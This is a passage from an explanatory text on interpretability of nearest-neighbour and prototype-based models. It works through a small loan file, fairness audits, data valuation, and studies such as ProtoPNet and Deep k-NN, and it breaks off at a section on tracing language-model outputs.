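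The proof for minimum sufficient reasons uses a well-known puzzle in which a city wants to post guards at as few crossroads as possible, so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. Barceló and colleagues showed how to turn any street map into a case base in which each feature stands for a crossroads and a smallest sufficient reason corresponds to a smallest set of guards. A fast general method for finding smallest sufficient reasons would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly. The puzzle is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists have never found a fast method for it and mostly believe that none exists, and the same then applies to finding smallest sufficient reasons.

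These results concern how the running time grows in the worst case, so a particular bank's file may be quite manageable. They don't make the decisions slower, and they don't prevent the bank from giving a minimal reason, or a reasonably close counterfactual, when the best one would take too long to find. They do affect what an outsider can verify. Anyone can confirm that a counterfactual works by running the changed application, but confirming that no closer one exists may be very hard. For sufficient reasons under l1 distance with k = 3, one applicant who fits the stated reason and got a different decision is enough to refute it, but proving that no such applicant could exist may take far too long.

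Barceló and colleagues also tested some of these computations on a 2020 laptop, using random data and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They report that even for NP-hard problems, they could compute explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases. In their discussion of the results, however, they give a lower figure of up to a thousand cases.

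One of their examples uses a program with k = 1 and a case base of handwritten 4s and 9s. Each image has 784 black or white pixels. The program correctly classifies a test image as a 4 because its nearest neighbour is a 4. The closest counterfactual changes 13 pixels, which makes the nearest neighbour a 9. Barceló and colleagues say that these pixels mark key differences in the digit's structure, which a person would have trouble picking out by comparing the test image with its neighbour. However, keeping these 13 pixels as they are would not guarantee a 4 if the other 771 could vary.

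The experiments cover counterfactuals and minimal sufficient reasons, and only for k = 1. They don't include the search for a smallest sufficient reason, or the cases with k = 3 where even checking a reason becomes hard. Barceló and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and leave open whether a fast method could find a sufficient reason close in size to the smallest.

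## Why the whole model stays hard to understand, and how far an overview can be recovered

Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals each explain a single decision. For an overview of the whole model, an auditor has only the case base, the distance measure, the value of k and the voting rule, because k-NN doesn't condense them into anything smaller. Linear regression, by contrast, reduces the same six loans to three numbers.

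Suppose an applicant, S, earns 61,000 and has missed three payments. The nearest cases are F at a distance of 1.00, C at 1.60 and A at 2.15. F and A repaid, so the bank grants the loan by a vote of 2 to 1. Yet every borrower in the file who missed three or more payments (C, D and E) defaulted. Someone who had read all six records would probably have expected a refusal.

The decision isn't obviously wrong, since S earns far more than any of the three defaulters and the regression would also lend, with a score of 0.54. But an auditor could have predicted the regression's decision from its weights, under which about 39,500 of extra income makes up for one missed payment. In k-NN, the trade-off depends on where the stored borrowers lie and isn't written down anywhere.

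With six cases and two features, a person can still work it out:

| Missed payments | The bank lends if income is |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | any amount |
| 3 | above 50,000 |
| 4 | above about 107,000 |
| 5 | above about 174,000 |

Nobody at the bank chose these thresholds. The 50,000 threshold is halfway between D's income and F's. An applicant with four missed payments and an income of 110,000 gets the loan because A earned 3,000 more than D. At such a high income, that difference makes A the third neighbour instead of D, even though D also missed four payments. No one in the file earns more than 61,000, so the bank has no evidence about applicants with incomes as high as 110,000.

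### The regions around the cases

The thresholds are easier to understand on a plot with income on one axis and missed payments on the other. If k is 1, each case determines the decision for every query that is closer to it than to any other case. These queries fill a region called the case's Voronoi cell. With straight-line distance, the border between two cells runs halfway between their cases. The bank lends to applicants in the cells of A, B and F and refuses the rest.

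If k is 3, the three nearest cases determine the decision in each region. Six cases can form 20 trios, and 11 of these are the nearest three somewhere on the map, if the map extends without limit in every direction. Four of the 11 trios lead to a loan. S falls in the region where A, C and F are nearest, as does the applicant with 110,000 a year and four missed payments.

The number of borders can grow very quickly as features are added. In a file of 800 loans with two features, at most 2,394 pairs of cells can share a border. With three features, every cell can touch every other, giving 319,600 borders. If k is 3 and there are enough features, each of the 85 million possible trios of loans can have its own region.

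These are upper limits, and many borders make no difference because the decision is the same on both sides. If all 800 borrowers had repaid, the model would have as many cells, but "lend to everyone" would describe it completely. The difficulty comes from the borders where the decision changes. An auditor can see these borders by colouring the map when there are two features, but nobody can draw the map for 20.

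### The dispute over whether k-NN is transparent

Christoph Molnar, who wrote the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, says that k-NN lacks global interpretability because it is inherently local and learns no global weights or structures. *Methods Overview*, a chapter in the book's current edition, distinguishes between models that people can interpret entirely, models with interpretable parts, and models whose individual predictions are interpretable. It reserves "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as very short trees, if the term applies to any model. Its example of a model with interpretable predictions is an image classifier that works like k-NN. Politecnico di Torino's *Lab 1 — Interpretable by Design Models* (2026), a university exercise, similarly lists decision trees as both globally and locally interpretable, and k-NN as only locally interpretable.

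*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* instead classes k-NN as a transparent model that needs no separate explanation technique. According to this survey, how transparent it is depends on the features, the number of neighbours and the distance measure. The survey doesn't include the size of the case base among these factors, although it says that a decision tree can become too large for a person to simulate.

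*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026) answers the objection that k-NN offers only local explanations. It argues that the nearest cases fully determine each prediction, with no approximation, so a person can "in principle" understand the model's behaviour across the whole dataset by examining the stored cases. It adds that each feature's influence can be observed directly through the similarity measure.

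The argument about the stored cases is correct but limited. The six loans do determine the table of thresholds, but producing the table took calculation, and just reading the loans would have suggested a different answer for S. The claim about features is weaker, because Q's distance from A came entirely from income, yet Q would have got the loan at any income. The study's classification is also weaker than its argument, since it places k-NN under algorithmic transparency, not among the models that a person can simulate.

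Guidotti and colleagues distinguish local from global complexity, which explains much of the disagreement. The *local complexity* of an instance-based model is the number of cases it retrieves for one decision, and its *global complexity* is the number it stores, together with the work of comparing them. With k = 3 and a file of 60,000 loans, the local complexity is 3 and the global complexity is 60,000. A decision tree with up to five levels of yes/no questions has at most five conditions to read for one decision and at most 32 rules in all.

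Molnar's objection is about the 60,000. The survey judges transparency by the features, the distance measure and the value of k, which mostly affect how hard it is to follow one decision. The number of neighbours behind one decision isn't always small either. The January 2026 study allowed k to go up to 100 when tuning its k-NN models, and a reviewer would find a list of 100 neighbours hard to read.

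Molnar's description is more useful to the auditor, because being able to work something out in principle doesn't help someone who has 60,000 records and a week. But the number of stored cases is only a rough guide to how complicated the decisions are, as the file of 800 repaid loans shows. This suggests looking for a smaller file that leads to the same decisions.

### Condensing the case base

Peter Hart, who had worked with Cover on the nearest-neighbour error limit, published a way to reduce the number of stored cases for k = 1 in his 1968 paper *The Condensed Nearest Neighbor Rule*. The method keeps one case, then goes through the rest and adds each case whose nearest kept case has a different label. It repeats this until a full pass adds nothing. The kept cases then classify every case in the original file correctly.

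When the method goes through the six loans from A to F, it keeps A, C and F. When it goes from F to A, it keeps only F and E. With these two cases, the bank lends to anyone closer to F than to E, so an applicant's income must exceed 23,400 plus about 8,700 for each missed payment. An auditor can quickly understand this whole model.

But the condensed file is a different model from the full one. Although it classifies A correctly, it reverses the decision on Q, an applicant almost identical to A. With the full file and k = 1, Q would get the loan, because A is only 0.20 away. With the two cases in the condensed file, Q is refused, because E (2.01 away) is nearer than F (2.10 away).

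The three-case file gives stranger results. An applicant with an income of 25,000 and three missed payments is 1.97 from A and 2.00 from C, so the bank lends. R, who has also missed three payments but earns 43,000, is closest to C and is refused. Under the full file with k = 1, the bank would refuse both, because E is closer to the poorer applicant than A is. Condensing the file has therefore made a higher income count against an applicant. If the bank kept k = 3 with these three cases, all three would vote on every application, and it would lend to everyone.

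Hart's method guarantees the right answer only for the cases already in the file, so a bank that condenses its file should use the smaller file to make decisions. If it decides from the full file but gives auditors the condensed one, the auditors will be studying a system that isn't in use. Before switching, the bank can test both files on recent applications and count how many decisions differ.

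Other methods of reducing a file keep typical cases from the middle of a group, or replace real cases with artificial ones that each represent several borrowers. An artificial case can make a good summary, but it has no loan record for a reviewer to check.

### Prototypes and criticisms

A bank can also pick a few cases to show what the file contains, without involving the model. Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo proposed a method for this in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016). It selects *prototypes*, which are representative cases, and *criticisms*, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly.

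The method needs a similarity score that is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance d grows, such as e^(−d²/2). It looks for prototypes that are spread through the space in roughly the same way as the whole file. For any case x, the remaining mismatch is

mismatch(x) = average similarity of x to all cases − average similarity of x to the prototypes

A large positive value means the prototypes leave out a part of the file, and a large negative value means they give a part too much weight. The criticisms come from the places where the mismatch is largest in either direction.

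With this similarity score, the best two prototypes for the loan file are A, who missed two payments and repaid, and D, who missed four and defaulted. Among the other cases, F has the largest mismatch, with an average similarity of 0.23 to the whole file but only 0.09 to the prototypes, so F is the criticism. This is useful to know because F is the unusual borrower whose vote helped S get a loan.

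Large files have too many combinations of prototypes to test each one, so Kim and colleagues add prototypes one at a time, choosing the best addition at each step. On the loan file, this picks C and then B, and the criticism becomes E, so an auditor who saw only those three cases would miss F.

A more basic limit is that prototypes describe the data rather than the model's decisions. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of explanations that use real examples, treats prototypes as a global form of explanation but notes that most methods select them without relying on the model. In the loan file, if the bank changes k from 3 to 5, it refuses Q instead of lending, but the prototypes stay the same. They would also stay the same if a clerk changed C's label, because the selection used no labels. A bank could select prototypes separately among the borrowers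 who repaid and those who defaulted, but this still wouldn't show where the decision changes from lending to refusing.

Some neural networks do use prototypes to make their decisions, and then the prototypes are part of the model.

### A distance measure that people can read

Besides the case base, an auditor also has to understand the distance measure. Fedele, Cascione and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Instance-Based Learning through Pairwise Distance Trees* that k-NN is fully interpretable only if the distance measure is transparent and uses a limited number of features.

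Their method replaces the distance formula with a decision tree:

1. Pair the training cases with one another, and compute the ordinary distance for each pair.
2. Describe each pair by the two cases' feature values, the differences between them, or both.
3. Train a tree to predict the distance from this description.
4. Use the tree's predictions to choose the neighbours, and let them vote as before.

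For loans, one path through such a tree might classify two borrowers as close if their incomes differ by less than 5,000 and their missed payments by no more than one. Because the tree is the same for every query, an auditor who reads it learns something about all the bank's decisions. Training such a tree on pairs from about a fifth of the cases worked about as well as using all of them. Fedele and colleagues also tested a constraint for trees that use the feature values themselves. After testing one person's income against a threshold, the tree must test the other's against the same threshold.

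All cases in the same leaf of the tree get the same distance from the query, so a tree with 16 leaves can produce only 16 distances. In the paper's example from a breast cancer dataset, two of the three neighbours are exactly 3.63 from the query. Only one of the three is also a neighbour under Euclidean distance, although both methods predict a malignant tumour.

The simplification also reduced accuracy. These are the average results for k-NN with k = 5:

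| Distance measure | Accuracy on nine small datasets | Accuracy on 11 larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 87.7% | 75.6% |
| Tree with up to 16 levels | 84.2% | 67.7% |
| Tree with up to 8 levels | 79.9% | 60.8% |

The paper calls the loss of accuracy modest, which is fair for the deeper tree on the small datasets, where the difference was not statistically significant. On the larger datasets, however, that tree loses eight percentage points, which is substantial. It also isn't very readable, because its 16 levels allow up to 65,536 leaves and a single explanation can include up to 16 conditions. The shallower tree is easier to read but loses nearly 15 points on the larger datasets.

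A related method, which compares each query with a few selected cases called pivots, did better. On the larger datasets, it was 71.5 per cent accurate with Euclidean distance and 71.9 per cent accurate with the shallower tree, still less than plain k-NN. Fedele and colleagues have not yet tested whether the trees help people make decisions, but they list this as future work.

Even a short and accurate tree would describe only how the program measures similarity. An auditor could use it to see that S resembles F, but would still have to look up whether F repaid.

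### Scoring cases across many decisions

The deletion test shows how much one decision depended on one case. To find which cases matter in general, an auditor can score every case on many decisions and average the results. A common method uses the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing a shared gain among the people who produced it.

Imagine adding the six loans to an empty file one at a time in random order. After each addition, the bank measures what share of the k votes would go to the applicant's true outcome. A case's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. There are 720 orders for six loans and far too many to list for 60,000. But Ruoxi Jia, David Dao and colleagues, in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019), showed that for k-NN with equal votes, it is enough to sort the n cases by distance and work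 inwards from the farthest. If mᵢ is 1 when the label of the i-th nearest case matches the outcome and 0 otherwise, then

vₙ = mₙ / n

vᵢ = vᵢ₊₁ + (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/k × min(k, i)/i

Suppose Q repays the loan and S defaults.

| Case | Value for Q | Value for S | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| C | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| D | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| E | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
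| F | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The values for each applicant add up to the share of correct votes, which was two thirds for Q and one third for S. F has the lowest average, so an auditor looking for weak records would start with F. The same calculation could narrow 60,000 past applicants' files to a few dozen suspicious ones.

The scores are easy to misread, though. F has a value of 0.17 for Q, although it had no vote and deleting it would change nothing. Its score comes from the smaller imaginary files in which it would have been among the three nearest. The averages also hide differences between applicants. A and C both average 0.08, but A counted toward the right judgment of Q and the wrong judgment of S, while C did the reverse.

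The values also depend on which applicants the bank uses and how their loans turned out. If S had repaid, F's value for S would have been 0.30 instead of −0.13. A score measures how useful a record was but doesn't show what the bank does with a particular kind of applicant, so the auditor couldn't learn from a list of the 50 most valuable cases that three missed payments are acceptable above 50,000.

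### Patterns that no single decision shows

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south in one year, and grants 700 of the northern applications and 550 of the southern ones. A reviewer reads some of the refusals from the south. In each one, at least two of the three neighbours defaulted, the neighbours' records are accurate, and the neighbours look comparable to the applicant, so the reviewer finds nothing to correct.

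The cause could still be in the file. Perhaps the southern branch records a loan as a default after 30 days without payment, while the northern branch waits 90 days. A southern record marked "defaulted" is correct by that branch's rule, so a reviewer who checks it against the paperwork will approve it. The difference can affect decisions even if the program doesn't use people's location. If southerners tend to have similar jobs and rents, their nearest neighbours in the data will often be other southerners, with labels from the stricter branch. Guidotti and colleagues give a well-known example of this kind of indirect link, where a person's neighbourhood acts as a proxy for nationality.

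Someone who reads a few dozen decisions can still miss the gap between the two areas. In a random sample of 20 applications from each area, the bank would on average have granted 14 from the north and 11 from the south, but about one such sample in five would by chance show no gap or a gap in the other direction. Across all 2,000 decisions, the gap is 150 loans, about seven times the usual random variation.

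The two kinds of check also test for different things. Guidotti and colleagues distinguish *individual fairness*, which requires similar people to get similar treatment, from *group fairness*, which compares the results for whole groups. Reading the neighbours mainly tests whether the bank treated an applicant like similar past borrowers. It relies on the bank's labels and its idea of "similar" without testing them, and both could be unfair to a group in every decision without making any one decision look inconsistent.

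An audit of many decisions can compute several measures of group fairness:

- *Statistical disparity* is the difference between the groups' approval rates, here 15 percentage points.
- *Conditional statistical disparity* makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the number of missed payments.
- *Equalized odds* requires equal approval rates among those who would repay, and also among those who would default.

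The choice of measure matters because the gap might disappear in the conditional comparison if southern applicants had missed more payments. But missed payments might reflect earlier unfair treatment, and then controlling for them would hide the problem. The bank can't test equalized odds from its own records, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can compare repayment rates among approved borrowers. A higher rate among southern borrowers than northern ones would suggest, but not prove, that the bank was holding southern applicants to a higher standard.

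An auditor can also run invented applications through the program, which takes little effort. *Methods Overview* describes the general recipe for such methods as sampling the data, changing something, collecting the model's predictions and combining the results. To find out whether a higher income ever counts against anyone, the auditor could add 10,000 to every past applicant's income and count the approvals that turn into refusals. A single one would show that it does. Finding none would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the auditor would have tried only some of the possible applicants.

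Averages can also hide individual decisions. S is one unusual applicant among thousands, so the loan to S would barely affect an approval rate. The rates in an audit also depend on who applied that year, so they can change even if the model stays the same.

Once an audit has found a gap, though, k-NN makes the cause easier to trace. If the bank has logged the neighbours behind each decision, it can list the cases that counted most often against southern applicants and see what they have in common. Seeing a hundred of these records together, many with defaults entered between 30 and 90 days after the last payment, would point the bank to the branch's rule, which it could not infer from three neighbours at a time.

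## When a neural network judges which cases are similar

Every check on the loan file relies on features that mean something to the person reading them. Photographs and sentences have no such features. A colour photo of a cat at only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and most of them change if the cat sits slightly further to the left. Two photos of the same cat can therefore be far apart when a program compares them pixel by pixel.

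In *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (IJCAI 2025), Ye, Leake and colleagues tested k-NN on raw images and on numbers that a trained neural network had computed from them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photos in ten classes such as frogs and aeroplanes, k-NN was right 33.9 per cent of the time with raw images and 64.7 per cent with the network's numbers. On photos of house numbers, accuracy rose from 46.9 to 86.9 per cent.

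An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input. The network processes an input in layers, each turning one list of numbers into another, and the last layer produces a score for every class. Training adjusts all the layers so that the last one can separate the classes, so photos of the same class tend to have similar lists just before that layer. In Ye and colleagues' image network, this list had 128 numbers. To use k-NN on these embeddings, the program passes every stored case through the network once, saves the embeddings, and then compares each query's embedding with them. Many programs compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and measures only how closely their directions match.

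A reviewer can still recount the vote, check the neighbours' labels and look at the neighbours themselves. But she can no longer break a distance down into parts she understands, such as income and missed payments. For two photos of dogs, the program could print what each of the 128 numbers contributed to the distance, but she wouldn't know what each number represents, so she couldn't tell whether the photos count as alike because of the breed, the lawn or the camera.

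The neighbours also depend on which of the network's internal numbers the developer uses. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) compared two choices on TinyImageNet, a set of small photos. The average class purity (how far the neighbours belong to one class) was 0.654 when they used the network's raw activations to find neighbours, and 0.713 when they used each feature's contribution to the network's output. They call this evidence preliminary, but it shows that "the most similar cases according to the network" is an incomplete description of a method without the numbers used to find them.

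Developers can take a majority vote among the neighbours' labels and use the result as the system's answer. They can also let the network answer by itself and look up similar cases to show beside the answer, but those cases play no part in computing it.

### Letting the cases decide

Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed an early method for finding similar cases with modern neural networks in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). Their method leaves the trained network unchanged but replaces how it reaches an answer. For each query, it finds the 75 nearest training examples at every layer and collects their labels.

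Suppose a network with four layers reads a digit on a house. The program collects the labels of 300 neighbours, of which 270 are "5" and 30 are other digits. It compares this result with 750 images that the developers held back from training. If 600 of these had at least 30 neighbours whose labels differed from the image's true label, "5" gets a score of 600/750, or 0.8. The program scores every digit this way and picks the one with the highest score. That score, called credibility, shows how well the stored cases support the answer.

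Credibility was useful when the training data contained no relevant cases. When a network trained on handwritten digits was shown pictures of letters, its usual confidence score averaged 33 per cent, while credibility averaged 6 per cent. Deep k-NN makes the computation traceable to cases, but a person who wanted to see everything behind one answer would have to look at 75 neighbours for each layer.

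Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, use a simpler method for text. They train a language model on the task, then fit a readable classifier, such as k-NN or a decision tree, to the embeddings from just before the model's final layer. This classifier, the wrapper box, makes the decisions. Su and colleagues stress that its cases explain the wrapper box and not the original network, which may answer the same query differently.

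The tests used 9,900 statements that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, and about 569,000 pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. k-NN stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy of all three language models in the main test. However, similar overall accuracy can hide a change in the kinds of mistakes made. With embeddings from the model DeBERTa, k-NN was slightly more accurate than DeBERTa itself on the toxicity task, but it caught only 68.3 per cent of the toxic statements, compared with 73.9 per cent for DeBERTa.

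Another of their results suggests that the readable part may contribute little to the classification. A wrapper box called L-means reduces the whole training set to two or three cluster centres and gives each query the label of the nearest centre. On the sentence pairs, this lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the language model. If three points can replace more than half a million examples, the network must already have sorted the sentences almost completely by class before the easily checked vote takes place.

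The same problem affects the deletion test. Su and colleagues looked for sets of training examples whose removal would change a decision. For k-NN they always found one, with a median size of 211 examples for the toxic statements and about 78 for the sentence pairs. A user contesting a typical decision would therefore need to challenge dozens or hundreds of examples. The embeddings also stayed fixed during the test, although the removed examples had helped to train the network that produced them. The test shows how the vote would change without those examples, but not how the system would have behaved if it had been trained without them.

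Ye and colleagues' system, NN-kNN, trains the embedding and the voting together. Each stored case has its own range, and its influence, called its activation, falls smoothly with distance from the query. At the starting range, B, the activation is about 0.98 for an identical query, 0.5 at distance B/2 and 0.02 at distance B. NN-kNN multiplies each activation by a learned weight for that case, adds up the results for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. Training can widen the range of a typical case or narrow that of an odd one.

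These are the accuracies of the three methods beside those of the plain networks:

| Method | Task | Plain network | Cases decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Deep k-NN | House numbers | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Deep k-NN | Traffic signs | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| Wrapper box (k-NN on DeBERTa) | Toxic statements | 82.8% | 83.7% |
| Wrapper box (k-NN on DeBERTa) | Sentence pairs | 91.8% | 91.0% |
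| NN-kNN | CIFAR-10 photos | 68.9% | 68.8% |
| NN-kNN | House numbers | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| NN-kNN | Film reviews, five grades | 37.6% | 36.8% |

In these tests, basing decisions on similar cases lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and sometimes not at all. The NN-kNN figures are the weakest evidence. The image network had only two convolutional layers, and Ye and colleagues stopped training each model when its accuracy on the test data levelled off, which probably inflated the accuracy of all the models. Accuracy also depended heavily on the embedding. When they attached NN-kNN to an already trained network instead of training the two together, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 58.5 per cent, below that of ordinary k-NN with the same embeddings.

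NN-kNN compares each query with a sample of the stored cases, 500 in one of the image tests, so a reviewer who wants to repeat a decision needs a record of the sample. For the review "I loved looking at this movie", the most activated case was the clearly similar "I loved this film". But Ye and colleagues also describe correct answers where the most activated cases belong to another class and many weaker cases outvote them. A list of the top three cases would then seem to contradict the answer. Ye and colleagues plan to test formally how well people understand these explanations, but have not yet done so.

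### Networks that compare parts of images

A prototype network compares a query with a fixed set of learned examples instead of searching a large file. *This Looks Like That* (2018), by Chaofan Chen and colleagues, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet. It compares parts of images, so it can match a bird's head in a new photo with a bird's head in a training photo.

The version for a standard set of bird photos has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. It classifies a photo as follows:

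1. The network divides the photo into a grid and computes an embedding for each place in the grid.
2. It measures the distance d from each prototype to every place and keeps the smallest.
3. It converts that distance into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies the scores by learned weights, adds them up for each species and chooses the species with the highest total.

The similarity score is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

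where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a distance of 0.1 scores 4.6 and a distance of 1 scores only 0.7, so a few very close matches can dominate the total.

During training, a prototype is a list of numbers that can't be viewed as an image. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how ProtoPNet makes it visible. The program searches all the training images for the part closest to the prototype and displays that part. It then replaces the prototype with that part's embedding, so the displayed image corresponds to the numbers used in the computation.

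The 2,000 prototypes and their weights are the same for every query, which for an auditor is an advantage over a large case base. She could look through all of them in a few days and find, for example, prototypes that show only branches or sky. *This Looks Like That* acknowledges that this design loses some accuracy compared with the best networks of its time. *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), still lists improving predictive performance among the field's main tasks and says that these models have not become a competitive alternative to explaining ordinary networks after the fact.

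A user would normally see only the prototypes with the highest scores, and these may not be enough to account for the answer. Suppose a network distinguishes cardinals from jays by three prototypes each and adds up the scores, none of which can be negative. The two highest scores are 4.0 and 3.0, both for cardinal prototypes. From these alone, a user can tell that the cardinal total is at least 7.0, but each jay prototype could score as much as 3.0, for a total of 9.0. If the third-highest score is 1.5 and also belongs to a cardinal prototype, the cardinal total is 8.5 and the jay total is at most 4.5, so the top three scores are enough to show why the network answered "cardinal".

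*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) turned this reasoning into a method. It looks for a set of facts about the embedding that guarantees the prediction, which gives a sufficient reason based on similarities instead of the query's own features. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond $L_2$*, extended the method to networks that use other measures of similarity, such as angle. They point out that ProtoPNet's creators recommended showing a fixed number of prototypes, but nobody knows in advance how many a given prediction needs. Their program therefore adds prototypes until those shown guarantee the prediction. This settles how many prototypes to show, but the guarantee is of little use to someone who can't see why the network matched a prototype to that part of the photo.

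### Whether the matches look alike to people

A match between two bird heads explains a decision only if the network and a person roughly agree on what counts as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet can treat image patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look alike.

In one experiment, the researchers took bird photos that ProtoPNet had classified correctly and changed some pixels, by amounts too small for people to notice, so that a prototype would match a different part of the bird. In one example, the network had matched a prototype of a head to the bird's head. After the change, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach with an even higher score. The species prediction stayed correct, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

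The other experiment tested a problem that could arise without deliberate tampering, for example when photos come from different sources. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photos of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files. They then gave the trained network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photo. The two looked much the same to a person, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed one. The network had apparently learned to recognise species partly by traces of compression, but the explanation still showed one bird's wing or head next to another's, so a reviewer would have had no reason to suspect the file format.

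The paper illustrates both problems with selected examples, so it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use. Hoffmann and colleagues present the paper as a call for caution and report that training on altered images makes ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the part of the photo that the model had matched with it. The study had nearly 1,000 participants and covered four explanation methods. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, they found no significant correlation. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example in which ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to matched pairs whose two images may look quite different to a person.

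Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected that this study covered only two prototype methods and one dataset, and that it asked for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people don't agree on what each grade means. They also objected to its use of ProtoPNet's usual display, which draws a rectangle around the matched region. In one of their examples, the network had responded to the background but the rectangle also included part of the bird, so someone looking at it could easily approve a match that the network never made.

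Davoodi and colleagues recruited people to judge six prototype methods on three datasets. They replaced the rectangles with outlines of the area the network responded to most strongly, and in their first experiment they asked people to choose the better of two prototypes instead of grading them. The criticisms make the exact figures in *HIVE* less reliable, but they don't remove the gap. Davoodi and colleagues also treat mismatched similarity as a known problem and list it among the three things every such method should be tested for.

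Later researchers have tried to narrow the gap, and Elhadri and colleagues describe two of their methods in a survey. One shows several image parts for each prototype, but a person still has to guess what the parts have in common. The other, LucidPPN, separates out the role of colour but gives no information about shape or texture. They conclude that the difference between human and computed similarity remains unresolved.

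The gap may also vary from one network to the next. *ProtoSSL* (2026) describes prototypes for electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and argues that researchers have to measure agreement with human judgment separately for each model. Seven final-year medical students judged whether its prototypes were good examples of a diagnosis and whether they convincingly matched new recordings. The paper reports that the prototypes support explanations people can interpret, and suggests that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have prototypes that people prefer. But the sample was small, and the students saw only recordings that the models had diagnosed correctly, while a doctor most needs the comparison when the diagnosis is wrong.

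### Showing cases after the network has decided

Many developers want to keep their network's own answers and add similar cases as an explanation, but *This Looks Like That* warns that such explanations aren't always faithful.

An example in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* shows what such cases can and can't reveal. A well-known network had labelled a photo of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had linked the mistake to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten "basketball" training photos nearest to Obama's in the network's last hidden layer. These photos showed seven black and three white players, usually with a ball of a similar colour in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the network's answer changed to "racket", and the nearest photos in that class showed white tennis players, many dressed in white like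 Obama and all on a green background.

The photos suggested that the ball mattered, and the cropping supported this but didn't rule out an effect of skin colour. The neighbours alone could not have shown whether the ball, skin colour, clothes or arm positions mattered, because the photos shared all of them. The search also covered only the class the network had already chosen. A display built this way always matches the network's answer, even if most of the nearest photos overall belong to another class.

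*Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) tested how often the nearest training image had the label that the network predicted, using 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. For MNIST, the handwritten digits, the labels matched for 96.2 per cent of images in the first layer examined and 99.8 per cent in the last. For CIFAR-10, agreement rose from 32.8 to 88.1 per cent, so even in the last layer, the nearest photo had a different label from the one the network predicted for 119 of the 1,000 images.

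Agreement alone doesn't show that the network relied on the neighbours. Yadav and Chaudhuri therefore took 500 test images, removed each one's nearest neighbours from the training data and trained a new network from scratch. These are the shares of predictions that changed:

| Neighbours removed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% |
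| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% |

After the network was retrained without the neighbours, 19 to 23 per cent of its CIFAR-10 predictions changed, but nobody can tell how much of that is due to the neighbours. Networks trained twice on identical data can disagree on some images, because training involves chance, and the paper doesn't report how many predictions change when the network is retrained on the full data. About as many predictions changed after removing one photo out of 50,000 as after removing 20, which would be strange if the missing photos were the cause.

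Two other results in the paper add to this doubt. Removing a test image's most helpful examples should raise the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. On CIFAR-10 the loss fell on average for every number of neighbours removed, and it fell for roughly seven in ten images. The original network may have been a little worse than the retrained ones. Yadav and Chaudhuri also removed examples chosen by influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected an output, and again 19 to 23 per cent of the CIFAR-10 predictions changed. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining training images usually hold enough information to make up for the missing ones.

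To settle the question, researchers would have to retrain the network several times with nothing removed and several times with random photos removed, and compare the rates of change. Meanwhile, a developer who shows cases after the fact can, with much less work, search all the classes and warn the user whenever the nearest cases have a different label from the network's answer.

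## Tracing a language model's output to examples

An image classifier makes one choice among a fixed set of classes. A language model chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word) from tens of thousands, adds it to the text and chooses again, so a 200-word answer involves at least 200 choices. Its training text can run to trillions of words. When a model gives a wrong dose for a medicine, people want to know which texts are responsible, and several kinds of system now show passages to answer that question. The system may have used a passage to compute the answer, found it afterwards because it resembles the answer, or estimated that training on it made the answer more likely.

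### Passages that help to compute the answer

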